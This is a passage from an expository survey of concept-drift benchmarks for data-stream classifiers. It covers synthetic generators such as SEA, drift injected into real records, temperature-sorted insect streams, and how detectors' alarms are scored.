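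SEA comes from Street and Kim's *A streaming ensemble algorithm (SEA) for large-scale classification* (2001). It draws three features uniformly between 0 and 10, and the third has no effect on the label. An example belongs to one class if $x_1 + x_2 \leq \theta$ and to the other if the sum is larger. scikit-multiflow lists 8, 9, 7 and 9.5 as the four values for the threshold $\theta$.

The size of a SEA drift is easy to calculate. The two relevant features place each example in a square with an area of 100, and the examples with a sum of at most $\theta$ fill a triangle in one corner. For thresholds up to 10,

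$$P(x_1 + x_2 \leq \theta) = \frac{\theta^2/2}{100} = \frac{\theta^2}{200}.$$

In SEA, 32% of examples fall below a threshold of 8 and 40.5% fall below 9, so moving the threshold from 8 to 9 relabels 8.5% of examples. A classifier that had learned the old rule perfectly would drop to 91.5% accuracy. Moving the threshold from 7 to 9.5 relabels 20.6%, so two experiments that both use "SEA drift" can differ a lot in difficulty.

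Noise makes the change harder to see. Haug and Kasneci (2020) made 10% of their synthetic data noisy in *Learning Parameter Distributions to Detect Concept Drift in Data Streams*. If noise flips one label in ten, the same classifier's error rises from 10% to 16.8% when the threshold moves from 8 to 9. $P(X)$ stays the same, so a detector needs the labels to find a SEA drift.

The Agrawal generator produces nine features and has ten labelling rules to switch between. Bifet, Holmes and colleagues (2009), in *New Ensemble Methods For Evolving Data Streams*, infer that its examples represent loan applications, although its makers never said so. The rotating hyperplane generator labels an example positive if a weighted sum of its features reaches a threshold, and it changes some of the weights slightly after every example. The builder knows how fast the rule is changing, but because the drift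 is incremental, there may be no single drift point.

Some researchers create an abrupt drift by restarting a generator with a new random seed. This only works if the seed affects the labelling rule. In MOA's version of the Agrawal generator, one setting controls the random examples and another chooses the rule. Changing only the first would mean recording a drift point where the data doesn't drift.

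Generators can also produce as many examples as an experiment needs. Bifet and colleagues argue for testing stream methods on tens of millions of examples under explicit memory limits, but the three real datasets they considered had between 45,312 and 1,000,000 examples.

### Gradual drift

Stream miners call the distribution $P_t(X,Y)$ a concept. For a gradual drift, Bifet and colleagues mix an old concept with a new one. The example at position $t$ comes from the new concept with probability

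$$f(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(t-t_0)/W}},$$

where $t_0$ is the centre of the drift and $W$ its width. MOA's *Tutorial 5* uses a stream of 100,000 SEA examples with the centre at 50,000 and a width of 20,000:

| Position | Probability of the new concept |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.8% |
| 40,000 (nominal start) | 11.9% |
| 50,000 | 50% |
| 60,000 (nominal end) | 88.1% |
| 70,000 | 98.2% |

By this formula, about 12% of examples still come from the old concept when the window ends, although the tutorial describes all examples after the window as coming from the new one. About 635 examples of the new concept should also appear before the window starts at position 40,000. If the threshold moves from 8 to 9, the old rule would label only about 54 of these differently.

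The recorded drift point is therefore partly a convention. *Simulating Concept Drifts with the DriftStream API* (2024), a tutorial for the related Python library CapyMOA, shows a drift centred on 10,000 with a width of 2,000. The software records this drift as running from 9,000 to 11,000. An alarm at 8,950 would be early by that record, although the mixture had already begun to change. Few detectors would notice so small a change, so this probably matters little in practice.

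Bifet and colleagues used the same formula to join real datasets on forest cover, poker hands and electricity prices, in that order, with each transition 5,000 examples wide. The joins are at known points, but each dataset may also contain drifts at unknown points. A deployed classifier is also unlikely to encounter a change as extreme as the one from forest cover to poker hands.

### Delay and false alarms

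A drift detector monitors a stream and raises an alarm when it finds evidence of change. Many detectors track a classifier's errors. For example, DDM (Drift Detection Method) raises an alarm when the error rate climbs about three standard deviations above its lowest level. Other detectors compare recent inputs with earlier ones and need no labels.

With a known drift point, an evaluator can measure how late an alarm came and how many alarms were false. Cerqueira and colleagues set a maximum delay $\delta_{max}$ and accept any alarm between the start of an injected drift and $\delta_{max}$ examples after its end. Alarms outside that window are false. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of drifts detected. (They also count recall in a way that credits repeated alarms for one drift, which makes no difference below.)

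Suppose a stream has 10,000 readings, with an abrupt drift at reading 6,050 and a maximum delay of 1,500 readings. One detector raises a single alarm at reading 6,650. Another ignores the data and raises an alarm every 100 readings.

| Measure | Single alarm | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 600 | 50 |
| Delay as a share of the maximum | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| False alarms | 0 | 85 |
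| Precision | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Average distance from the drift to the nearest alarm | 600 | 50 |
| Average distance from each alarm to the drift | 600 | 2,600 |

The clock has the shortest delay because its alarms are so frequent that one is bound to come soon after the drift. Haug and Kasneci saw this with a real detector, DDM, which raised alarms at almost every step on four of their datasets and got perfect recall. Its average delay on two datasets was 0.00 batches.

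*How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) reviews the measures in the last two rows and six others, comparing them on 20,000 randomly generated sets of drifts and alarms. The correlations between measures reached only about 0.5 in absolute value, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on another.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. Retraining a classifier at each alarm and judging the detector by the classifier's accuracy requires no drift dates, but high accuracy doesn't show that the alarms matched the drift. Komorniczak cites a 2017 experiment by Albert Bifet in which retraining at fixed intervals, without detecting drift at all, gave better accuracy than any detector he tested.

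### Injecting drift into real records

Synthetic labelling rules are much simpler than most real ones, so researchers also make semi-synthetic streams by injecting a change into real records at a point they choose. They usually shuffle the records first to spread out any drift already present.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, built on a 2010 method by Indrė Žliobaitė that picks some features at random and exchanges their values within one class. They found the results erratic because the outcome depended heavily on which features were picked. So they ranked the features by how much information each gives about the label, and exchanged the values of either the top or the bottom quarter halfway through the stream. The table gives a classifier's percentage accuracy on the second half for three of their six datasets.

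| Dataset | No change | Top quarter exchanged | Bottom quarter exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.6 | 60.1 | 99.9 |
| Wine | 100 | 67.6 | 100 |
| Bank | 83.2 | 56.2 | 84.7 |

Both versions altered the same number of features, but only one harmed the classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic counted every alarm in the bottom-quarter streams as false. A detector that compares input distributions raised one to three alarms per stream, and one that tracks errors raised none. The first detector's alarms did correctly signal drift, since the inputs had changed, although the classifier did not need retraining. Cerqueira and colleagues would count an alarm after such a change as correct. Whether input-based detectors raise too many false alarms therefore depends partly on whether the benchmark is meant to test for changes in the data or for harm to a classifier.

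A drift can also affect only part of the data. In *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, Aguiar and Cano (2023) built 2,760 streams that differ in how many classes change and whether a class changes completely or partly. They point out that a drift confined to one region can be hard to detect and still ruin the predictions there.

In *Data stream generation through real concept's interpolation*, Komorniczak and Ksieniewicz (2022) create incremental drift by transforming the features of a static dataset with a matrix of random numbers. They draw a new matrix for each concept and interpolate between the matrices, so the features change smoothly from one concept to the next. If the stream must be longer than the dataset, their program repeats records. A classifier may then receive transformed copies of examples it has already trained on, which may not happen in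 real streams.

### The same detectors under four kinds of drift

Cerqueira and colleagues turned injection into a large benchmark. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Shuffle a real dataset.
2. Draw a drift point $d_s$ at random, between 50% and 80% of the way through.
3. Leave the examples before $d_s$ alone and transform those after it.
4. Run a classifier through the stream by test-then-train evaluation, and record the detector's alarms.
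5. Repeat with a new shuffle and a new drift point.

They use four transformations. The gas readings from the 36-month dataset are among their seven sources, so they can serve as the example.

| Transformation | Example with the gas readings | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Class prior: randomly drop examples of one class | Some toluene readings disappear | $P(Y)$, and usually $P(X)$ |
| Label swap: give one class another's label | Every ethanol reading gets the label "acetone" | $P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(Y)$ |
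| Feature permutation: reorder the columns | The 128 numbers trade places | $P(X)$, and $P(Y \mid X)$ where old and new inputs overlap |
| Feature filtering: drop examples in which one feature is above its earlier median | Only the lower half of one sensor measurement's range remains | $P(X)$, and usually $P(Y)$ |

For a gradual drift of width $w$, the probability of transforming the example at position $t$ rises in a straight line:

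$$p(t) = \frac{t - d_s}{w}, \qquad d_s \leq t \leq d_s + w.$$

The width for the gas data is 1,500 readings. If the drift starts at reading 8,000, the probability of transforming a reading is 0.2 at reading 8,300 and 0.8 at reading 9,200, and the program transforms every reading from 9,500 onwards. Unlike the mixture in MOA, this mixture has an exact start and end. The maximum delay is also 1,500 readings, so an alarm counts as correct up to reading 11,000.

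The benchmark covers 14 detectors, 7 datasets and 4 transformations, each in an abrupt and a gradual version. Each combination has 50 trials, which gives 2,800 streams per detector. To avoid tuning a detector on its own test data, Cerqueira and colleagues chose its settings on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. The classifier was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive.

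The table shows average ranks among the 14 detectors for abrupt drifts, where 1 is best, with the average F1 in brackets.

| Detector | Monitors | Feature permutation | Feature filtering | Class prior | Label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 1.0 (0.98) | 12.7 (0.02) | 13.1 (0.00) | 13.1 (0.00) |
| SEED | Errors | 2.7 (0.61) | 4.4 (0.24) | 3.9 (0.30) | 1.1 (0.37) |
| STEPD | Errors | 3.7 (0.53) | 3.4 (0.26) | 4.3 (0.28) | 2.4 (0.33) |
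| ADWIN | Errors | 7.6 (0.27) | 4.1 (0.24) | 4.1 (0.31) | 7.1 (0.16) |
| GMA | Errors | 7.7 (0.13) | 9.0 (0.10) | 8.7 (0.12) | 7.3 (0.15) |
| EWMA | Errors | 12.9 (0.00) | 9.7 (0.09) | 9.4 (0.06) | 10.9 (0.03) |

ABCD(X) ranked first on every dataset when the feature columns were permuted and near last when the labels were swapped. It could not have detected the label swaps, because they leave the inputs unchanged. In a benchmark with only feature permutations, it would have looked like the best detector by far. Sethi and Kantardzic altered only features, and so did Haug and Kasneci in most of their real datasets.

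ABCD(X)'s failure on feature filtering is more surprising, since filtering does change the inputs. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that detectors without labels do better on changes to the features, but for ABCD(X) this holds only for permutation. ABCD(X) compresses the inputs and tracks how well it can reconstruct them. Filtering removes some kinds of readings and adds no new ones, so the remaining readings are probably as easy to reconstruct as before. Permutation reorders the columns, which produces combinations the detector has never seen.

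Most F1 scores in the table are low, and the clock provides a baseline for them. On the gas data, a clock with closely spaced alarms would have a precision of about $1{,}500/13{,}910 = 0.11$ and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.19. The other datasets are mostly longer relative to their maximum delay, so the clock's average F1 over all seven would be only about 0.10 on abrupt drifts. EWMA did worse than that on all four transformations, and GMA did only slightly better. GMA still had the best average rank for gradual feature filtering, with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.07, which means that about 13 of every 14 alarms were false.

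The error-based detectors can score low on filtering even if they work well. Removing half of the inputs may leave a classifier just as accurate on the rest, and then there is no rise in errors to detect.

The label swap works in only one direction, so ethanol becomes acetone but acetone stays acetone. In the two datasets with only two classes, Electricity and NOAA (weather records), every example after an abrupt swap therefore has the same label. The classifier can soon be right every time by always predicting that label, so an error-based detector has only a short burst of mistakes to detect.

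Cerqueira and colleagues used label swaps on Electricity to check whether their detector rankings depend on the classifier. They report that the rankings largely hold across five classifiers, with some big exceptions. The Page-Hinkley test, one of the worst detectors in the main experiments, had an F1 of 0.02 with the Hoeffding tree but 0.78 with OzaBoost, a method that combines many classifiers. They suggest that Page-Hinkley has fundamental limitations, but this difference suggests that its poor performance was at least partly due to the classifier.

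*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) describes a less artificial way to change labels, using production data from the online retailer Trendyol. One rule labels records by visual similarity and makes about 22% of them positive, while the other uses text similarity and makes about 45% positive. Switching between the rules changes the labels but not the inputs. The rules disagree on about 57% of records, so a complete switch is a much larger drift than moving SEA's threshold from 8 to 9. For each record, the program also stores the intended strength of the drift and whether the label actually flipped, so an evaluator can compare a detector's signal with both the size and the date of the drift.

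Cerqueira and colleagues also ran 12 error-based detectors on Agrawal, SEA and STAGGER. They found that SEED, STEPD and the error-monitoring version of ABCD again did well in most cases, and they take this as broad support for the rankings on real data. ABCD is a partial exception, with an F1 of 0.57 on abrupt Agrawal drifts but only 0.07 on abrupt SEA drifts.

On real records, most detectors had more trouble with gradual drifts, which Cerqueira and colleagues call systematically harder to detect. The synthetic streams showed the reverse, with a higher F1 for the gradual version in 32 of 36 comparisons. This may be because the window for correct alarms includes the whole transition, so it is longer for gradual drifts. But the same rule applied to the real records, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Which drift speed is harder to detect seems to depend on the stream.

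### What shuffling removes

Shuffling makes it possible to identify false alarms. In the original gas data, an alarm in the middle of the record might be a response to sensor ageing, so nobody could show that it was false. After shuffling, the injected drift is the only systematic change.

But shuffling also removes daily cycles, seasons and runs of similar examples. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions preserve the dependence on time. (In some real streams the label often repeats from one example to the next, and a method can exploit that without learning anything from the inputs.)

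Shuffling the records probably makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in use. DDM calculates its standard deviation as if errors were independent. Suppose correct and wrong predictions come in runs of ten, so that ten outcomes carry about as much information as one independent outcome. The true standard deviation is then about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times the calculated one. Chance alone would put the error rate more than three calculated standard deviations above its mean about 17% of the time, compared with about 0.1% if errors were independent. A detector tuned on shuffled records could therefore raise far more false alarms on the same records in their original order.

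*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) includes two real datasets in which earlier researchers had identified when drift occurred. It counts any alarm before the batch containing the drift as false. The drift in these datasets is not artificial, but its timing comes from the earlier researchers' analysis, and an early alarm could be a response to drift that they missed. Another option is to sort real measurements by a recorded condition, as researchers have done with data from insect sensors.

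### Recombining real inputs and real labelling rules

Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026), in *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, try to keep more of the original drift. They separate a stream's changing inputs from its changing labelling rule and then recombine them:

1. Split a real stream into $n$ batches at places where an offline drift detector finds changes.
2. Shuffle the examples within each batch to remove any remaining drift, and test whether the batches differ from one another.
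3. Train a model, such as a random forest, to predict the probability of each label from the inputs and the batch number.
4. Take the inputs of each batch and draw labels for them using the batch number of every batch in turn.
5. Draw examples from the resulting $n^2$ batches in whatever order the experiment needs.

With an early and a late batch of gas readings there are four combinations. Starting from early inputs with the early rule, the stream can change in three ways:

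| | Early rule | Late rule |
|---|---|---|
| Early inputs | Starting point | Real drift only |
| Late inputs | Virtual drift only | Both |

The builder chooses when the drift occurs, but the differences between batches come from the data. The label swap, by contrast, changes how inputs relate to labels in a way that no sensor would.

However, the mixed combinations are only as reliable as the model's predictions. Suppose that ageing has produced late readings unlike any in the early batch. To label them by the early rule, the model must predict which labels they would have had in the early period, when no such readings occurred. Hinder and colleagues recommend checking the model with cross-validation, but this can only compare predictions with existing labels, so it cannot check the mixed combinations directly.

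They used such streams to test the common belief that real drift does more harm than virtual drift. They trained five kinds of classifier on 400 examples and tested each on three sets of 200: one without drift, one with real drift and one with virtual drift. They repeated this 500 times per stream and counted how often performance was worse on each set with drift than on the set without it. If drift had no effect, this would happen about half the time.

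On five synthetic streams, including SEA and Agrawal, real and virtual drift both usually harmed the classifiers, and real drift did so more often. Both effects were much weaker on streams made from five real datasets, where virtual drift did slightly more harm than real drift to every classifier except the linear support vector machine. Hinder and colleagues attribute the difference to the synthetic streams' simple labelling rules. A classifier can learn such a rule almost perfectly, so nearly every changed label becomes a new mistake. A simple rule also tends to carry over to new inputs, so virtual drift does little harm.

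This is good evidence that the usual synthetic streams exaggerate the difference between real and virtual drift, but weaker evidence that virtual drift does more harm in real data. In two of the five datasets, Credit Card and Http, the natural real drift was too weak to use, so Hinder and colleagues flipped labels in parts of the input space. They also made versions of the other datasets with added flips. The flips make it harder to find that virtual drift does more harm, because they strengthen only real drift. But they also reintroduce some of the artificiality that the method was meant to avoid.

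Only Electricity, Forest Cover Type and Nebraska Weather supplied natural real drift. On these three datasets, virtual drift harmed all five classifiers more than real drift did. But Forest Cover Type describes squares of land, so its batches may differ more by place than by time. Only the other two datasets clearly record change over time.

The measure also records how often performance fell, but not by how much. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, scores on two test sets of 200 examples typically differ by about 4 percentage points by chance alone. A true loss of 1 point would appear as a decrease about 60% of the time, and a true loss of 10 points about 99% of the time. So even if virtual drift lowers performance slightly more often than real drift, their average losses might be nearly equal, or a few large losses might make the average higher for real drift.

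The small training set of 400 examples matters most in a second experiment, where Hinder and colleagues added 200 examples from a drifted distribution and tested on the original one. This imitates a system that has failed to discard outdated data. The extra examples usually made the classifier worse on synthetic streams with real drift, but they improved it more often than not on the real datasets without added flips, even when the labelling rule had changed. Hinder and colleagues conclude that drift does not always call for retraining and that drifted examples can still be useful.

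That seems right for a classifier that is short of data. Going from 400 to 600 examples can reduce its errors substantially, even if some of the added labels are wrong. A classifier that already had 40,000 current examples would gain very little from 20,000 outdated ones, and the wrong labels among them would still bias it towards the old rule. The experiment did not vary the size of the training set, so it can't show at what size adding outdated examples becomes harmful.

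## Can real measurements be sorted so that a known condition drives the drift?

A builder can also create drift at a known point by changing only the order of the records. In the method Souza and colleagues describe, the builder chooses a recorded condition that affects the measurements, such as temperature, and sorts the records by it. The builder draws records at random within each value to remove any other pattern, and deletes the condition from the inputs. A condition with unordered values, such as the make of a sensor, usually gives abrupt drift, while an ordered one can give incremental drift if the stream moves through its values step by step.

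Deleting the condition matters because it can turn virtual drift into real drift. Call the condition $H$, and suppose that the relation between inputs and labels never changes at any fixed value of $H$. A model that sees $H$ can learn $P(Y \mid X, H)$ once and keep it. A model that does not see it faces

$$P_t(Y \mid X) = \sum_h P(Y \mid X, H=h)\,P_t(H=h \mid X),$$

which can change whenever the mix of conditions does. Suppose that a certain wing-beat frequency comes from mosquito species A 80% of the time at 24°C but only 30% of the time at 34°C. Without the temperature, a model must switch its answer from A to B as the stream warms up.

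Sorting measurements by a known condition suits records that could have arrived in another order, such as those of insects flying past a sensor. It suits electricity prices less well, because each price depends partly on the one before.

### The insect streams

Souza and colleagues applied this method to data from a mosquito trap that identifies insects in flight. An infrared light shines between two mirrors, and a phototransistor records how the light flickers when an insect's wings and body partly block it. Wing-beat frequency is one of the most useful clues to the species, but it changes with temperature.

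They put the insects in chambers with adjustable temperature and humidity. Each collector inside a chamber held only one species, so they knew the correct label of every recording. Over about three months in São Carlos, Brazil, they tried many combinations of temperature (20°C to 40°C) and humidity (20% to 90%) and recorded about a million passages by 17 species.

Most of the streams have six classes, the males and females of only three mosquito species. Each example has 33 features computed from the light signal. The builders rounded the temperature to the nearest degree, used it to order the examples and then removed it. They made five temperature patterns, each with balanced and imbalanced classes, plus a randomly ordered control, making 11 streams. The table gives the change points of the balanced versions.

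| Stream | Temperature | Examples | Listed change points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Rises from 20°C to 40°C | 57,018 | Throughout |
| Abrupt | Starts at 30°C, jumps to 20°C, then to about 35°C, then jumps three more times | 52,848 | 14,352; 19,500; 33,240; 38,682; 39,510 |
| Incremental-gradual | Falls from 37°C to 35°C, alternates between 35°C and 23°C, then rises to 27°C | 24,150 | 14,028 |
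| Incremental-abrupt-reoccurring | Rises from 20°C to 40°C three times, with a sudden drop between rises | 79,986 | 26,568; 53,364 |
| Incremental-reoccurring | Rises to 40°C, falls back to 20°C, rises again | 79,986 | 26,568; 53,364 |
| Out-of-control (imbalanced only) | Random order | 905,145 | "Throughout" |

In the incremental-reoccurring stream, these positions mark where the temperature reverses direction, not where drift starts, because the temperature was already changing. Counting alarms elsewhere as false would therefore penalise a detector for detecting a real change. The last two changes in the abrupt stream are only 828 examples apart, so a detector that compares windows of 1,000 examples can hardly separate them.

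Cerqueira and colleagues write that no earlier work offers a principled way to score detectors against known drift points in real-world data. The abrupt insect streams come close to allowing this, because their measurements are real and the people who built them know where the temperature jumps.

These jumps change both the inputs and the relation between inputs and labels. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured both changes in the abrupt stream, on scales from 0 to about 0.69. At the five change points, the inputs changed by 0.26 to 0.31 and the input-label relation by 0.13 to 0.24. The relation was almost the same in the first, third and last of the six segments, differing by at most 0.03. The stream therefore contains at most about four clearly different labelling rules, although Souza and colleagues mark six concepts.

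### Does old data mislead?

Forgetting old examples helps a model only if they conflict with new ones. If mosquitoes at a new temperature only produced unfamiliar readings, the model could learn those and keep everything it had already learned. Souza and colleagues call this conflict temporal overlap, meaning that the classes overlap more when data from different periods are pooled than they do within any one period.

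They tested for it with females of two species, *Aedes aegypti* and *Culex quinquefasciatus*, using 2,500 examples of each at six temperatures. They trained one random forest for each temperature and another on all six temperatures together, and scored both approaches by cross-validation. All figures are percentages.

| Temperature | 24°C | 26°C | 28°C | 30°C | 32°C | 34°C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
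| Overlap in wing-beat frequency | 29 | 32 | 28 | 23 | 19 | 5 | 23 |
| Accuracy of separate models | 86 | 87 | 88 | 89 | 92 | 98 | 90 |
| Accuracy of the shared model | 66 | 81 | 88 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 84 |

With all the temperatures pooled, the overlap in wing-beat frequency was 36%. The shared model did worse even though it had six times as much training data as each separate model, which is good evidence that examples from other temperatures hurt its performance. Both species were equally common at every temperature, so a change in class proportions cannot explain the result.

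But more than half of the total gap came from 24°C, and there was no gap at 28°C. Without 24°C, the averages would be 91% and 88%. Each separate model was also trained on thousands of examples from exactly the right temperature. A model that adapts to a stream first has to detect the change and collect new examples, so it would probably gain less than six points.

### How often do labels repeat?

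Souza and colleagues also ran a baseline that ignores the inputs and always repeats the last label. They took its poor performance as evidence that successive labels in the insect streams depend little on each other. If six equally common classes came in random order, the baseline would be right about 17% of the time. On the five balanced streams, it scored 16.0% on the incremental stream, 29.0% on the abrupt stream, 38.4% on the incremental-gradual stream, and 40.5% and 42.4% on the two recurring streams, so the claim holds only for the incremental stream.

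Those scores can occur without long runs of identical labels. Suppose that in part of a stream, one class makes up 61% of the examples and the other five share the rest equally. Even in random order, two neighbouring labels would then match about 40% of the time, since $0.61^2 + 5 \times 0.078^2 \approx 0.40$. Parts of a stream can be this uneven even when the classes are balanced over the whole stream.

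In *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) report results that suggest this is most of the explanation. They score each method by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). They calculate it separately for each block of 50 examples, so a method can't score well just because one class is common for a while. By this measure, repeating the last label is nearly worthless.

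They also retrained decision trees every 50 examples, either on the last 500 examples or on all earlier examples. The table shows their kappa scores beside the accuracy that Souza and colleagues report for repeating the last label.

| Balanced stream | Repeating the last label: accuracy | Repeating the last label: kappa | Tree trained on last 500: kappa | Tree trained on whole past: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
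| Incremental | 16.0% | −0.02 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Abrupt | 29.0% | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Incremental-gradual | 38.4% | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Recurring (one of the two) | 40.5% or 42.4% | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

Training on recent data gave better results every time. On the recurring stream, a tree trained on only the last 50 examples scored 0.45, well above the tree trained on the whole past. This supports the finding that old data can be misleading, this time with all six classes.

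However, the advantage of recent data is larger on streams where labels repeat more, rising from 0.04 on the incremental stream to 0.28 on the recurring one. A recent window reflects the current class proportions as well as the current temperature, so some of its advantage may come from those proportions rather than from how temperature affects the way mosquitoes fly. Four streams are too few to separate the two effects. The same doubt applies to Oda's measurements, since class proportions alone can change $P(Y \mid X)$, as in the two-reading gas sensor example.

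The position of the repeated labels makes this worse. In the balanced abrupt stream, Souza and colleagues found them near examples 14,000, 19,000, 40,000 and 52,000. The first three are close to temperature jumps, and the last is close to the end of the stream. Some classes may have run out towards the end of a temperature block, leaving the others to fill it. Whatever the cause, the class proportions probably shift at about the same time as the temperature, so a drop in accuracy there may reflect both changes.

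Label repetition also affects a comparison between types of drift. Souza and colleagues conclude that the algorithms generally have more difficulty with incremental changes. In the balanced versions, their best method, Adaptive Random Forest (a set of trees that replaces members when their errors rise), scored 64.3% on the incremental stream and 74.3% to 77.9% on the others. But the incremental stream is the only one of these without label repetition. In the imbalanced versions, where repetition is about equal across the five patterns, the same method scored 78.9% on the incremental stream and 77.6% to 80.0% on the others. The evidence that incremental drift is harder is therefore weak, although the trees' lower kappa on the balanced incremental stream suggests that repetition doesn't explain the whole difference.

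### Alarms without drift

The randomly ordered control has 24 classes and should contain no drift. Its description is a little confusing, because Souza and colleagues also list changes "throughout all the stream" and mention new classes emerging over time. Random order can explain the new classes, since the rarest class has only 17 of the 905,145 examples, and the first of them would typically come after tens of thousands of others.

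Every alarm on the control is therefore false. The table compares several detectors' alarms on the control and on the balanced abrupt stream. In both cases, the detectors monitored a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model.

| Detector | Alarms on the abrupt stream | Per 10,000 examples | Alarms on the control | Per 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 7 | 1.3 | 237 | 2.6 |
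| CUSUM | 8 | 1.5 | 155 | 1.7 |
| STEPD | 28 | 5.3 | 444 | 4.9 |
| SEED | 21 | 4.0 | 98 | 1.1 |
| DDM | 5 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.03 |
| EWMA | 90 | 17.0 | 0 | 0 |

STEPD found all five changes in the abrupt stream, but it raised alarms almost as often on the control, which had no changes, so its perfect record is less impressive than it looks. The comparison is not exact, because the control has four times as many classes and a less accurate classifier.

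False alarms did not necessarily hurt accuracy. On the control, EWMA raised none, and its classifier scored 46.0%, the same as naive Bayes without a detector. ADWIN raised 237, and its classifier scored 49.9%. If the order really is random, a gain in accuracy from resetting a model is not evidence of drift.

Some of the other insect streams are awkward for testing detectors because they have long stationary periods or cause only weak shifts in performance. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) note these problems in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* but keep the streams in their comparison of ten detectors to reflect the variability of real data.

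### What sorting leaves out

The insects got older over three months, and the instruments may have changed too, but a stream sorted by temperature doesn't show these changes in the order they happened. Souza and colleagues say that random sampling within each temperature eliminates all sources of drift other than temperature.

That is true within a temperature block but not necessarily between blocks. If they recorded most of the passages at 35°C in a later week, a jump to 35°C would also be a jump to older insects. They did vary humidity from 55% to 80% at a constant 28°C, and found no clear effect on the wing-beat frequency of female *Aedes aegypti*. This makes humidity a less likely confounder, at least for that feature and species, but it doesn't rule out age or the state of the equipment.

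Keeping each species in its own collector could cause a similar problem. If the collectors' sensors differed slightly, a classifier might learn to recognise the sensor as well as the insect, much as the classifier in the wind-tunnel study recognised when a gas had been recorded.

The class proportions are artificial too. Souza and colleagues varied them over time to imitate influences such as daily activity and predators. Even in the control, which contains everything they collected, the proportions depend on how many insects of each class they kept and how active those insects were. Data from a real trap would also reflect daily temperature cycles and have long gaps when a species is inactive. Souza and colleagues argue that their temperature changes could all occur in real use, but accept that readers might call the data "semi-real".

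Later papers often drop this qualification. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) describes the drift as "natural", and *IDK-S* (2025), which uses the data to test anomaly detection, refers to "five real changes". In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues say they chose the imbalanced streams because these "preserve the natural temporal order and class prevalence" of the original data. But the builders reordered the imbalanced streams by temperature, just as they did the balanced ones.

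### Sorting by a feature or a place

Sun, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation for Regressive Analyses on Evolving Data Streams*, adapted the idea to regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a numeric feature that is correlated with the target.
2. Sort the records by it and cut them into chunks, one for each concept.
3. Train a generative network on each chunk and use it to produce as many artificial examples as the stream needs.
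4. Join the concepts directly for an abrupt drift. For a gradual drift, shuffle the examples on either side of the join together. For an incremental drift, sort them by the chosen feature instead.

The generators can produce long streams, but the examples are no longer measurements. One source dataset describes 4,177 abalones, shellfish whose age the model must predict from their size and weight. The version with abrupt drift has 200,000 examples in four concepts, so each generator produces 50,000 examples after training on only about 1,000 real abalones.

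Sun and colleagues remove the sorting feature from the incremental streams, because its steady rise or fall would reveal the drift. The abrupt and gradual streams keep all their features, so the model's inputs include the condition that defines each concept. By the equation above, sorting alone then causes only virtual drift in these streams. The separately trained generators may add other differences, but there is much less reason to discard old examples than in the insect streams.

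The speed of the drift hardly affected overall performance. Sun and colleagues tested four regression methods and measured the share of the target's variation that each explained. That share differed by less than 0.01 between the abrupt and gradual versions for every method and data source. The three gradual transitions take up only 15% of each stream, so an average over the whole stream would hide most of their effect.

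For electricity prices in New Zealand, Sun and colleagues defined concepts by city and by how far ahead the model must predict: 4 hours in Auckland, 6 hours in Hamilton, 24 hours in Wellington and 30 minutes in Dunedin. Only the change to Dunedin made a significant difference to performance. Dunedin is the only one of the four cities on the South Island, and they suggest that prices may work differently there. But Dunedin also has by far the shortest forecast, and a price is normally easier to predict half an hour ahead than a day ahead. Using the same forecast length in all four cities would separate the two explanations.

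## What does ordering a dataset by date reveal?

Sorting insect recordings by temperature produces a drift with a known cause and position, but the recordings never arrived in that order. Sorting records by date keeps real changes in roughly the order they happened, though nobody knows in advance where those changes are or what caused them.

### From dated records to a stream

The builder has five things to settle:

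1. Choose which date counts. A record may have a date for the event itself, for its capture (when someone took the photograph or reading), for its upload, and for its arrival at the system that will use it.
2. Sort the records by that date.
3. Group them into periods, either of equal length or with equal numbers of records.
4. Hold out some records from each period for testing, or use the whole of the next period as the test set.
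5. Decide how far ahead to test: on the next record, the next period or the next ten years.

The choice of date can change the order a good deal. Take four photographs from a sharing site:

| Photograph | Taken | Uploaded | Place in capture order | Place in upload order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | June 2005 | January 2011 | 1 | 4 |
| Laptop | March 2007 | March 2007 | 2 | 1 |
| Camera | August 2009 | September 2009 | 3 | 2 |
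| Smartphone | December 2010 | December 2010 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose the builder trains on everything up to the end of 2010 and tests on 2011. In capture order, the desktop computer is a training example, although nobody running a model on the site in 2010 could have had it. In upload order it is a test example, and a mistake on it looks like a failure to keep up with 2011, although the picture shows a room in 2005. Capture order suits a study of how computers have changed, and upload order suits a study of what the site's own classifier would have faced. (If the correct labels arrive later still, their dates matter too.)

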